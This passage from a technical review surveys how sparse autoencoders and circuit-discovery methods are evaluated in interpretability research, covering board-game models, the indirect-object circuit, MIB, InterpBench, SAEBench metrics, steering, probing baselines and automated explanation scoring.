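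Coverage also depends on how common the properties are. A latent that fires on every input has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for a property present in a share $p$ of inputs. If an Othello disc of a given colour is on a given square in a quarter of inputs, this F1 is 0.4. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties hold at once, so the latent's average F1 across properties is at most about 0.08. This difference may be why the random-weight model scored higher in Othello than in chess.

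The older proxies partly agreed with the new scores. The SAEs that scored best on both board measures lay near the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, where researchers already expected to find good SAEs. But SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on the board measures than those with 4,096, even though the two widths looked equally good on that curve. Some of that advantage could come from chance, since coverage uses the best latent for each property and a wider SAE has more latents to choose from.

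Karvonen and colleagues used only activations from just before white's moves, because the interpretable latents usually described pieces relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". The two descriptions agree when white is about to move. Using every move would have lowered SAEs' scores even when they had found the right features. In Othello, for example, a latent that perfectly detected "my disc is on this square" would have had an F1 of only about 0.5 as a detector of black discs, because half of its firings would have been for white ones.

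Another mismatch involved a latent that fired when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. It earns no credit when scored against the list of piece positions. The researchers acknowledge that their lists reflect their own knowledge of the games and may omit concepts the models use. The Othello model is still a test case for interpretability, for example in *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which is about detecting rule violations.

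### A task whose circuit researchers had traced

In a language model, the closest equivalent to a known board is a task whose mechanism someone has already worked out. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that performs the task. Most of the circuit's components are attention heads, which move information between tokens. According to their analysis, the circuit detects the repeated name and its position, then copies the other name.

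Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, turned this account into a reference dictionary. They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object, the repeated name and the order in which the names first appear. The feature for an attribute value $v$ is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

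$$u_v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{attribute} = v] - \mathbb{E}[x], \qquad x \approx \mathbb{E}[x] + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}} .$$

Averaging isolates each attribute because the indirect object, the other name and the order of the names vary independently in these prompts. Averaging over all the prompts with Mary as the indirect object cancels out the effects of the other name and the order. To change Mary to Anna inside the model, a researcher subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's.

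They compared dictionaries in three ways:

- For approximation, they replaced activations with reconstructions and measured how well GPT-2 still did the task. They also removed the reconstructions to see whether performance fell as far as it did when they replaced the activations with their average.
- For control, they changed an attribute by removing and adding as few features as possible. They compared the result with what GPT-2 predicts when it receives the activations from a prompt that really has the new attribute.
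- For interpretability, they looked for latents that detect an attribute value, or a simple combination of values, with a high F1.

The reference dictionary did well on approximation, and its edits agreed with the real substitution more than 80% of the time. This supports the assumption that GPT-2 uses something like the three attributes, although other descriptions of the prompts might fit just as well.

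SAEs trained only on prompts from this task approximated the activations less well than the reference dictionary. With these SAEs, two to six changes could alter the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. SAEs trained on general web text did worse, and often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect. They controlled the model no better than task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.

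Yet the general SAEs did well on the interpretability test. Many of their latents detected particular names or positions, matching the known roles of the attention heads. An evaluator who looked only at the labels would have missed the failure of control. However, the SAEs were not extensively tuned, and the study covers one task in one small model.

Comparison with the reference dictionary also revealed two failures. The first occurred at one attention head, where both names affected GPT-2's answer by a similar amount, but the SAEs learned latents for the indirect objects and few for the repeated names. The indirect-object features were slightly larger, and when the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. SAEs trained with a squared-error loss can therefore miss a feature that affects the model's answer because it is slightly smaller than another.

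The second failure was that the SAEs often split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. In a toy version with two clouds of points, the researchers showed that an SAE with enough randomly initialised latents can achieve a lower loss than one with exactly one latent per cloud.

The control test partly allows for unfamiliar features, because it chooses the best latents for each prompt regardless of what they mean. But it still depends on the chosen attributes. Suppose a correct dictionary had latents for combinations such as "Mary is the indirect object and comes first". Reversing the order of the names would then require removing one latent and adding another for each name. That makes four changes, compared with two for the reference dictionary, so an SAE with these latents would appear less precise even if GPT-2 used the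 combinations. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### The same question across several tasks

*MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended this kind of test to more tasks and larger models. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that carries a given variable. It uses interchange interventions, which run a model on one input but replace part of its activations with the values from another input.

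For example, the sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, and 30 + 47 does not. If some features encode whether a 1 is carried, then copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such interventions in which the model's answer matches the prediction of a simple causal description of the task.

Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up activations. For neurons and SAE latents, they trained a mask to select the units that best carry each variable. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, learned directions for each variable. The table gives percentage scores for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers.

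| | Position of the correct answer | Continent of a city | Carrying the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 | 75 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 33 |
| Selected SAE latents | 54 | 64 | 32 |
| Whole activation vector | 43 | 48 | 29 |

SAE latents did no better than neurons, which they were meant to improve on as units of analysis. Supervised search did much better on the first two variables, so suitable directions existed for them. Splitting a feature across several latents can't alone explain the SAEs' result, because the mask can select as many latents as it needs. However, a latent that mixes the answer's position with something else would score lower, because copying it changes both. That penalty would be unfair if the model used the same mixture.

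The assumption about the model may be wrong for the last column. No method did better than chance on Gemma, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a variable for carrying the 1. If they don't, a low score doesn't count against an SAE. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the model might store the variable in a non-linear form. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components improved substantially on this track in a shared task built on the benchmark. If models store some variables this way, an SAE that represents each feature by one direction may be unable to isolate them however well it is trained.

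### Concepts that are present but may not be used

A forecasting model allows a more direct comparison between finding a concept in a network and showing that the network uses it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) examines a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings suggested by option prices, for options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The data cover 45 trading sessions. The quantities that describe each option and the market are specified in advance, so they can serve as reference concepts.

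A standard analysis gave encouraging results. Five families of concepts recurred across random seeds, including interest rates, the fund's price and moneyness (how far an option's strike price lies from the market price). Linear probes on the latents also predicted four of the reference quantities on new data, explaining 27% to 49% of their variance.

The study then patched single latents, changing each one and measuring the effect on the forecast. It compared these effects with those of random latents from the same SAE. Moneyness had an effect 4.49 times its baseline, while the other four families had effects at or below theirs. A combination of moneyness and past skew (the difference in implied volatility between options with low and high strike prices) also had a larger effect than random pairs of latents, but the evidence was weaker ($p = 0.030$).

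The evidence is a little weaker than the study's conclusion that the concepts an SAE encodes and the concepts a network uses are distinct populations. If many latents share a concept, changing one of them may have little effect even though the network uses the concept. The baseline also comes from random latents, which may themselves affect the forecast, so an effect equal to the baseline shows only that a latent matters no more than a typical one. Still, the comparison with random latents changed the conclusion for four of the five families, and neither the probes nor stability across seeds had revealed the problem.

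### Training a known computation into a network

All these tests leave some doubt about what the network computes. One way to remove that doubt is to write a program first and then build a network that runs it. The tool Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but most of the weights in these compiled networks are zero and the networks have no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained more ordinary-looking transformers to follow known programs.

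Their method assigns each step of the program to a component of the new network. Let $H$ be the program, $M$ the network, and $\text{Int}(M, b, s, V)$ the output of $M$ on input $b$ when component $V$ takes its value from input $s$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{Int}(H,b,s,V),\ \text{Int}(M,b,s,\Pi(V))\big) + w\sum_{b,s}\text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{Int}(M,b,s,U)\big),$$

along with the ordinary loss on the task. Here $\Pi(V)$ is the component assigned to step $V$, $U$ is a component outside the circuit, $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$, and $w$ is a weight. The first term makes the assigned components behave like the steps of the program. The second makes the output stay the same when the researchers interfere with anything else.

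Earlier work used only the first term. Gupta and colleagues found that this was not enough, because a network could pass every test on its assigned components while other components also influenced the answer. They used both terms to train the 16 networks in their main evaluation until each network passed all the interventions on validation data. The full collection has 86 networks, including one that performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task.

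Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand showed no clear difference between two automated methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing. On these networks, whose circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better at identifying the true connections.

Even here, the answer is not completely certain. Setting components outside the circuit to zero often changed the output, but replacing them with their average did not. The second term allows these components to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each network performs only one task and has too few features for a meaningful test. They suggest training networks that perform many tasks at once.

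### When a circuit score prefers the worse circuit

Circuit research has its own version of the reconstruction problem. Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, or how little the model's output changes when they replace everything outside the circuit, but a faithful circuit need not be the one the model uses. In *MIB*, a method that measures the effect of each connection separately found the most faithful circuits for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. On a network with a known circuit for the same task, it identified the connections less well than random guessing. The two results come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples than the other methods.

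In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness more systematically, using ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in pretrained language models with published circuits. They swapped some parts of each reference circuit for others to create alternatives of equal size. They scored faithfulness by how much a circuit's output probabilities differed from the full model's. Then they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, for one task, a valid answer. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

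With the usual method, which replaces the rest of the model with activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of alternatives, depending on the task. The rate was 13.2% to 24.4% among circuits that four automated methods found in the pretrained models, so the failure affects choices researchers face in practice.

Most of these errors were small. For the altered circuits in pretrained models, the median loss was one percentage point, which is three answers out of 300 on tasks with one answer per prompt. In about one in nine errors, the loss was at least five points. Setting the rest of the model to zero gave much worse results. On a task about comparing years, it raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, with an average loss of more than 25 points.

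The study counts a circuit as better if it reproduces more of the model's answers, even if it is further from the known mechanism. On several InterpBench tasks, automated methods found circuits that reproduced more answers than the reference circuit. This criterion avoids penalising a different but equally good circuit, but it also means that most of the comparisons are between two behavioural scores.

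Comparisons with the built-in circuits come closer to a test against truth. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with activations from other prompts, faithfulness scores ranked a worse, altered circuit above the reference in at most 9.3% of comparisons on any InterpBench task, and the average losses were below half a point. When they were replaced with zeros, the rate exceeded 70% on two tasks. The zeros may partly explain the higher rate, since InterpBench circuits can rely on constant contributions from the rest of the network.

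Geng and colleagues argue that the replaced signals distort the conditions in which a circuit normally works. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. For 96 pairs, they found a combination that corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the errors. But they tested only misranked pairs, so the experiment can't show how often the same procedure would overturn a correct ranking.

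## SAEBench: rankings that change with the metric

Ordinary language models have no known board positions or built-in program to check an SAE against, so researchers compare SAEs on them mostly with proxy metrics. SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) includes eight of these metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes it as the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. No type of SAE came first on all eight, and the types with the best reconstruction were not the ones that separated concepts best.

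Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types: L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated and p-annealing. The Gated SAE calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. P-annealing starts with the L1 penalty and gradually changes it during training into one that is closer to counting active latents. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The researchers trained each SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, using the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

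Two of the eight metrics, loss recovered and the automated interpretability score, need no labelled concepts. The other six do.

### Finding a labelled concept

Sparse probing in SAEBench covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. One task is to tell whether a short biography describes a nurse. The evaluator averages each latent's activation over the whole text, then chooses one latent for the classifier. The score is the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 new texts. The evaluator repeats the test with two and five latents.

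The scores fall in a narrow range, so they barely distinguish the SAEs. But every SAE scores clearly above the 65% that the same procedure reaches when applied to single entries of the activation vector.

A later variant, sae-probes, is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) and uses 113 datasets. One task is to tell from a name such as "Inwood basketball courts" whether a place is in Manhattan. The variant also adds an L1 penalty to the classifier and chooses the penalty's strength by cross-validation, testing several strengths on held-back training examples. These changes make the score less noisy.

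The absorption metric adapts the first-letter test of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues so that it counts partial absorption and works in late layers. For each letter, Karvonen and colleagues use sparse probing to find the main latents, then measure how much of the letter probe's direction comes from other latents. If $m$ is the amount that the main latents contribute along the probe's direction and $o$ is the amount from other latents with a positive contribution, the score for one token is

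$$\text{absorption} = \frac{o}{o + m}.$$

Suppose the main "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the token "short" and a latent for "short" contributes 3. The absorption score for that token is 0.75. A token scores 0 if the main latents already account for the whole direction. SAEBench reports 1 minus the average score, so higher is better.

The metric has optional thresholds for excluding latents barely related to the letter, but the published settings turn these thresholds off, so small accidental overlaps with the probe's direction also count as absorption.

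### Removing or changing a concept

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned something it shouldn't have. The evaluator trains it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns gender as well as profession. The evaluator then sets to zero the latents that contribute most to a separate gender probe, usually 20 of them, and tests the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

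$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{ablated}}$ are the classifier's accuracy before and after the change, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession without the bias. If these are 60%, 74% and 95%, the SCR score is 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies the same idea to several classes and needs no biased data. The evaluator trains one probe for each of five professions, such as dentist and attorney, and picks the latents that matter most to each. Let $D_{ij}$ be the drop in accuracy of the probe for class $j$ when the latents for class $i$ are set to zero. Then

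$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \ne j}\, D_{ij}.$$

If removing each profession's latents costs its own probe 20 percentage points and the other probes 3 points, the TPP score is 0.17.

Both tests set latents to zero because this removes a concept completely only if the evaluator has found every latent that carries it. By contrast, strongly amplifying a few latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others.

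RAVEL tests edits to the language model itself, such as the one that places Paris in Japan. The evaluator runs the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the edited activations back into the model. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of other facts, such as the language of Paris. A supervised method that also learned its own directions scored 0.87. For comparison, a widely used Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.71 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

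In the unlearning test, the evaluator tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the model. The evaluator finds latents that fire often on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia text, and sets them to large negative values whenever they fire. The model then answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and about unrelated subjects such as geography and US history. The test counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit. The evaluator discards any edit that reduces accuracy on the unrelated questions to 99% or below. An edit that cut biology accuracy to 70% and kept unrelated accuracy above 99% would therefore count, while a stronger edit that cut both to 50% would not. Gemma-2-2B answered well enough for this test to work on only one of the existing question sets.

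### Matryoshka wins on most metrics but not on reconstruction

At L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best reconstruction for their sparsity, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1. Between 100 and 500, most types reconstructed about equally well, but p-annealing and L1 were still worse.

Matryoshka SAEs were fifth in that order but did best on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of L0: sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30% to 40% on the metrics with the clearest differences, particularly SCR and absorption.

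Matryoshka's lead grew with the number of latents. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the width from about 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every type of SAE. Absorption got worse for every type, but only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell for most types but generally rose for Matryoshka. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction and interpretability would conclude that wider SAEs are better.

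Removing 20 latents changes a smaller share of a wide SAE, which could automatically lower its SCR score. But when Karvonen and colleagues tried removing between 5 and 500 latents, the decline persisted for most SAE types. L1 SAEs were an exception. Their SCR scores also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though they remained the lowest.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a wide SAE replace one general latent. The nested design of Matryoshka SAEs counteracts this splitting. The labels in these tests are general, such as gender, profession and the language of a text. An SAE with separate latents for several kinds of nurse would score lower even if the model had those narrower features. The higher scores of Matryoshka SAEs could therefore mean that they recover more of the model's features, or only that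 their latents are closer to the categories people label.

Tests on artificial data disagree about how well Matryoshka recovers known features, so they don't settle the question. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representations of the labelled concepts. If so, SCR measures the language model as well as the SAE.

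In SAEs with 16,000 latents, many metrics also reached most of their final value within the first 50 million of 500 million training tokens. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments with another type of SAE, most latents were still far from their final form at that point, so task scores may level off while the dictionary is still changing.

### The best L0 also depends on the metric

Choosing L0 by one of these metrics can give a very different answer from choosing it by another.

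| Metric | L0 with the best scores | Best SAE type at typical L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High | BatchTopK (below 100) |
| Sparse probing | Often moderate | Matryoshka |
| SCR | Often moderate | Matryoshka |
| Absorption | High | Matryoshka |
| TPP | Above 400 | Matryoshka |
| RAVEL | Above 400 | Matryoshka |

Low L0 often helps interpretability, so researchers have usually kept it between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise, but that range suits neither TPP nor RAVEL. They suspect that a low L0 forces the SAE to combine several concepts in one latent. This would fit the hedging that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was below its true value, but it would not explain why SCR, which resembles TPP, does not show the same pattern.

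Which SAE type scores highest also depends on L0. Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead above an L0 of 200, so a TPP or RAVEL comparison at the L0 with the highest scores could have a different winner from one at an L0 of 100. L1 SAEs were the weakest type on reconstruction, but L1 SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the highest sparse probing score with a single latent.

In Gemma Scope SAEs, layer mattered too. Unlearning scores were near zero in the last layer tested of both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, however many latents the SAE had. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the score would hide conflicts between metrics.

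### Interpretability and steering

Steering means pushing a model towards a concept by adding a direction to its activations as it generates text. If latents with clear meanings gave better control, researchers could choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability score. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE types and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents, and none was a Matryoshka SAE.

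For each SAE, they measured the interpretability of 1,000 latents and chose 100 at random for steering. To steer with latent $j$, they changed the activations to

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's decoder direction, $m_j$ sets the scale (for example, the latent's maximum activation), and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. They tried six strengths on five instructions and used the best one on five others.

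The scoring came from *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. For example, a model steered towards "cake" and asked about its favourite food might give a relevant answer about cake that reads awkwardly. With ratings of 2, 2 and 1, the answer scores 1.5.

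Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs. If $C$ pairs of SAEs are in the same order on both scores and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}, \qquad \text{share in the same order} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}.$$

They found a tau of 0.298, so the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for tau is 0.16 to 0.42, or 58% to 71% of pairs. Tau is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation on the same data. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.30 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.43.

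Differences in sparsity may explain part of this modest relationship. Among SAEs with the same L0, tau averaged 0.17, with an interval that included zero. Tau was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 and −0.22 at about 520, but each value comes from only 15 SAEs.

The interpretability and steering scores differ partly because the interpretability score depends on the encoder but not the decoder, whereas steering uses the decoder direction. Both scores also depend on the written explanation, since the steered answer has to contain the concept it describes. A wrong explanation can therefore lower both scores even if the latent matches a real feature. This shared weakness should raise the correlation between the scores, which makes the modest one observed more striking.

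### Choosing latents that steer well

Most latents steered badly, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, depending on the model. To find better ones, Wang and colleagues amplified each latent and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. They ranked latents by the size of the change, tested groups of them and kept the best group for each SAE. Average scores rose to between 0.29 and 0.40, about 50% higher than with an earlier selection method.

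After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. At that value, 54% of pairs are in the same order on both measures. In the October 2025 preprint, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had instead compared interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection and found a tau of −0.07.

The published version concludes that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering latents. The experiment does not quite show this, because it compares the steering scores of selected latents with the average interpretability of the whole SAE, and the selected latents might be unusually easy or hard to interpret. The result does show that an SAE's average interpretability poorly predicts how well its best latents steer.

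### Comparisons with simple supervised methods

The comparisons so far have been between SAEs, but even the best SAE may do worse on a task than a simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this for probing. Their baselines were five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression, trained directly on the activations. They ran most of the tests on Gemma-2-9B.

For each of 113 datasets, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. Comparing the two results measures what SAEs add for a researcher who already has the other methods. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

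Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of four poor-data conditions, where SAEs had seemed more likely to help. The conditions were small training sets (as few as two examples), very unequal classes, randomly flipped labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

In one of the failures, a latent was narrower than its explanation, "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English, where chance is 0.5. When the researchers translated the text into French, its score fell to 0.64, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The model may have a separate feature for the English words, in which case the latent is correct and the explanation is incomplete. Or the model may have one feature for living rooms in any language, and the SAE found only part of it. The probing score can't distinguish these cases.

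When SAE probes could use every token in a text but the baseline could use only the last one, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. When the baseline could also use every token, they won only 8.7% of the time. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, describes this as a repeated pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

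Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE types published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes using the newer types did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Improvements in reconstruction over that period brought little measurable benefit for probing.

*AxBench* found that SAEs were worse for steering than prompting, and worse than a simple direction computed as the average activation on labelled examples with the concept minus the average on those without it. A poor choice of latents may explain much of this. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and describe latents, and report that SAEs then came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. They also found evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering with interpretable latents, whereas Wang and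 colleagues saw the strongest link between interpretability and steering at the lowest L0.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is evidence that SAE dictionaries contain useful directions for many of the benchmark's concepts. It doesn't show that a researcher could have found those directions without labels, which is the reason for using an SAE.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

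### Usefulness and discovery are different aims

One objection is that these comparisons test SAEs on a task they were not built for. A probe requires someone to name a concept and label examples of it, whereas an SAE produces candidate features without labels, including ones nobody thought to look for. An SAE could be worse than a probe at detecting harmful intent and still reveal something unexpected about how a model represents it.

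Losing to a probe also says little about feature recovery when labels are plentiful. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. Suppose that an oracle SAE has the true feature directions $f_i$, that these are perpendicular, and that each latent measures its feature by $\langle f_i, x\rangle$. A linear probe on the latents with weights $w_i$ then computes

$$\sum_i w_i \langle f_i, x\rangle = \Big\langle \sum_i w_i f_i,\; x \Big\rangle,$$

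which is itself a linear probe on the activations. Even a perfect dictionary therefore gives the probe nothing new. With superposition, the oracle could help a little by removing interference, but its main advantage would be that it needs fewer labels when a concept depends on only a few features.

The tests with few examples are therefore the most informative about recovery. If an SAE had one latent for each labelled concept, its probe would only need to pick out that latent, while the baseline would have to learn weights for 3,584 dimensions. SAE probes gained no average advantage even in these tests, which suggests that the SAEs did not isolate most of the labelled concepts well. This result is weaker evidence about the model's own features, because a label such as "this headline appeared on the front page" may not correspond to any single feature. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge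 that even the model's true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary probing.

They also looked for cases where SAEs revealed something new. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one of the latents that best separated the two classes fired mainly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts more often with a space. But they got the same clue from logistic regression by running it on other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

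In another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single latent helped identify wrong labels. It was more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but both methods had about the same overall accuracy when judged by corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. Logistic regression again found many of the same errors.

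In these examples, SAEs still have the advantage that they can split the information a classifier captures in a single best-fitting direction into several latents, which a researcher can examine separately. None of these comparisons measures recovery, meaning whether those latents match separate features in the model. A test of discovery needs features that the evaluator knows but the SAE's training does not use, such as the piece positions in the chess model.

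## What automated interpretability scores respond to

Automated interpretability is the only SAEBench metric that evaluates individual latents without labelled concepts, so researchers can apply it to latents that nobody thought to look for. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for neurons in GPT-2. A model called the explainer writes an explanation of the latent's firing, and a model called the scorer predicts the firing from that explanation. The score depends on the latent and on how researchers choose the passages, obtain the explanation and test it.

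### From activations to an explanation

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version of the method for SAEs. They ran ten million tokens through a language model and its SAE and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then showed 40 passages of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe the pattern.

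An explanation based only on passages that activate the latent most strongly tends to be short and specific but fits the weaker activations poorly. One based on passages from the whole activation range can be too vague. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, illustrates both errors with a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

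Testing an explanation only on a latent's strongest activations can't show whether it also fits weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues therefore drew their test passages evenly from the whole range of activation strengths. On these passages, explanations based on the strongest activations did worse than the others, particularly where the latent fired weakly.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues tested explanations by correlating predicted and actual activations, and Cunningham and colleagues later did the same for SAEs. Researchers call this test "simulation". To save money, they usually run it on a small "top-and-random" sample, which mixes passages with the strongest activations and passages chosen at random.

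Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that cost at most about a fifth as much:

- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones make the latent fire.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

An explanation that names the right words but omits the context in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

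### One latent in a detection test

An invented example shows how detection treats the two kinds of error. Suppose the "stop" latent fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, 60 times after "don't" and 40 times after "won't", and another 900 passages contain "stop" in other contexts. The test uses 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones, as Paulo and colleagues' test did, so about one of the random passages will contain "stop". Assume the scorer applies each explanation perfectly.

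| | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (of 100) | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| False positives (of 100) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.995 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Precision on all 100,000 passages | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 on all 100,000 passages | 0.18 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The broad explanation scores almost as well as the correct one, although nine in ten of its predictions would be wrong on ordinary text. The narrow explanation scores much lower on the test but has a far higher F1 on the full set. The latent fires in half of the test passages but in only one in a thousand passages overall, so the test contains very few of the false positives that a broad explanation would produce.

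EleutherAI acknowledges that random passages are a weak test of precision. It also tried a harder test, using passages that activate other latents with similar decoder directions, but this test did not fully account for latents that fire together.

### Metrics tested on units with known functions

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested such metrics on units whose function is known, such as a classifier's output neurons, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect metric would get 1, and random guessing would get about 0.

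Ordinary correlation did best, with 0.88. F1 got 0.81, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating inputs, got 0.80. Correlation on a top-and-random sample, the usual form of simulation scoring, got only 0.66.

A second experiment made correct explanations worse by removing half of the concept's labels or adding as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound metric should fall in both cases. Correlation, F1 and three other metrics passed, but balanced accuracy and top-and-random correlation often did not fall when the false labels made the concept too broad.

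For balanced accuracy, a short calculation shows why. Suppose that a unit fires on a share $p$ of inputs, and an explanation covers all of them plus an equal number of others. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1 - \frac{p}{2(1-p)}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2}{3}.$$

When a unit fires rarely, an overly broad explanation barely lowers balanced accuracy. Suppose an explanation matches every input that activates the unit and an equal number that don't. If the unit fires on one input in a thousand, the explanation's balanced accuracy is 0.9995, while its F1 is 0.67 however rarely the unit fires. Detection scoring with equal numbers of activating and random passages estimates balanced accuracy, so it has the same weakness. This affects most SAE latents, because they fire rarely.

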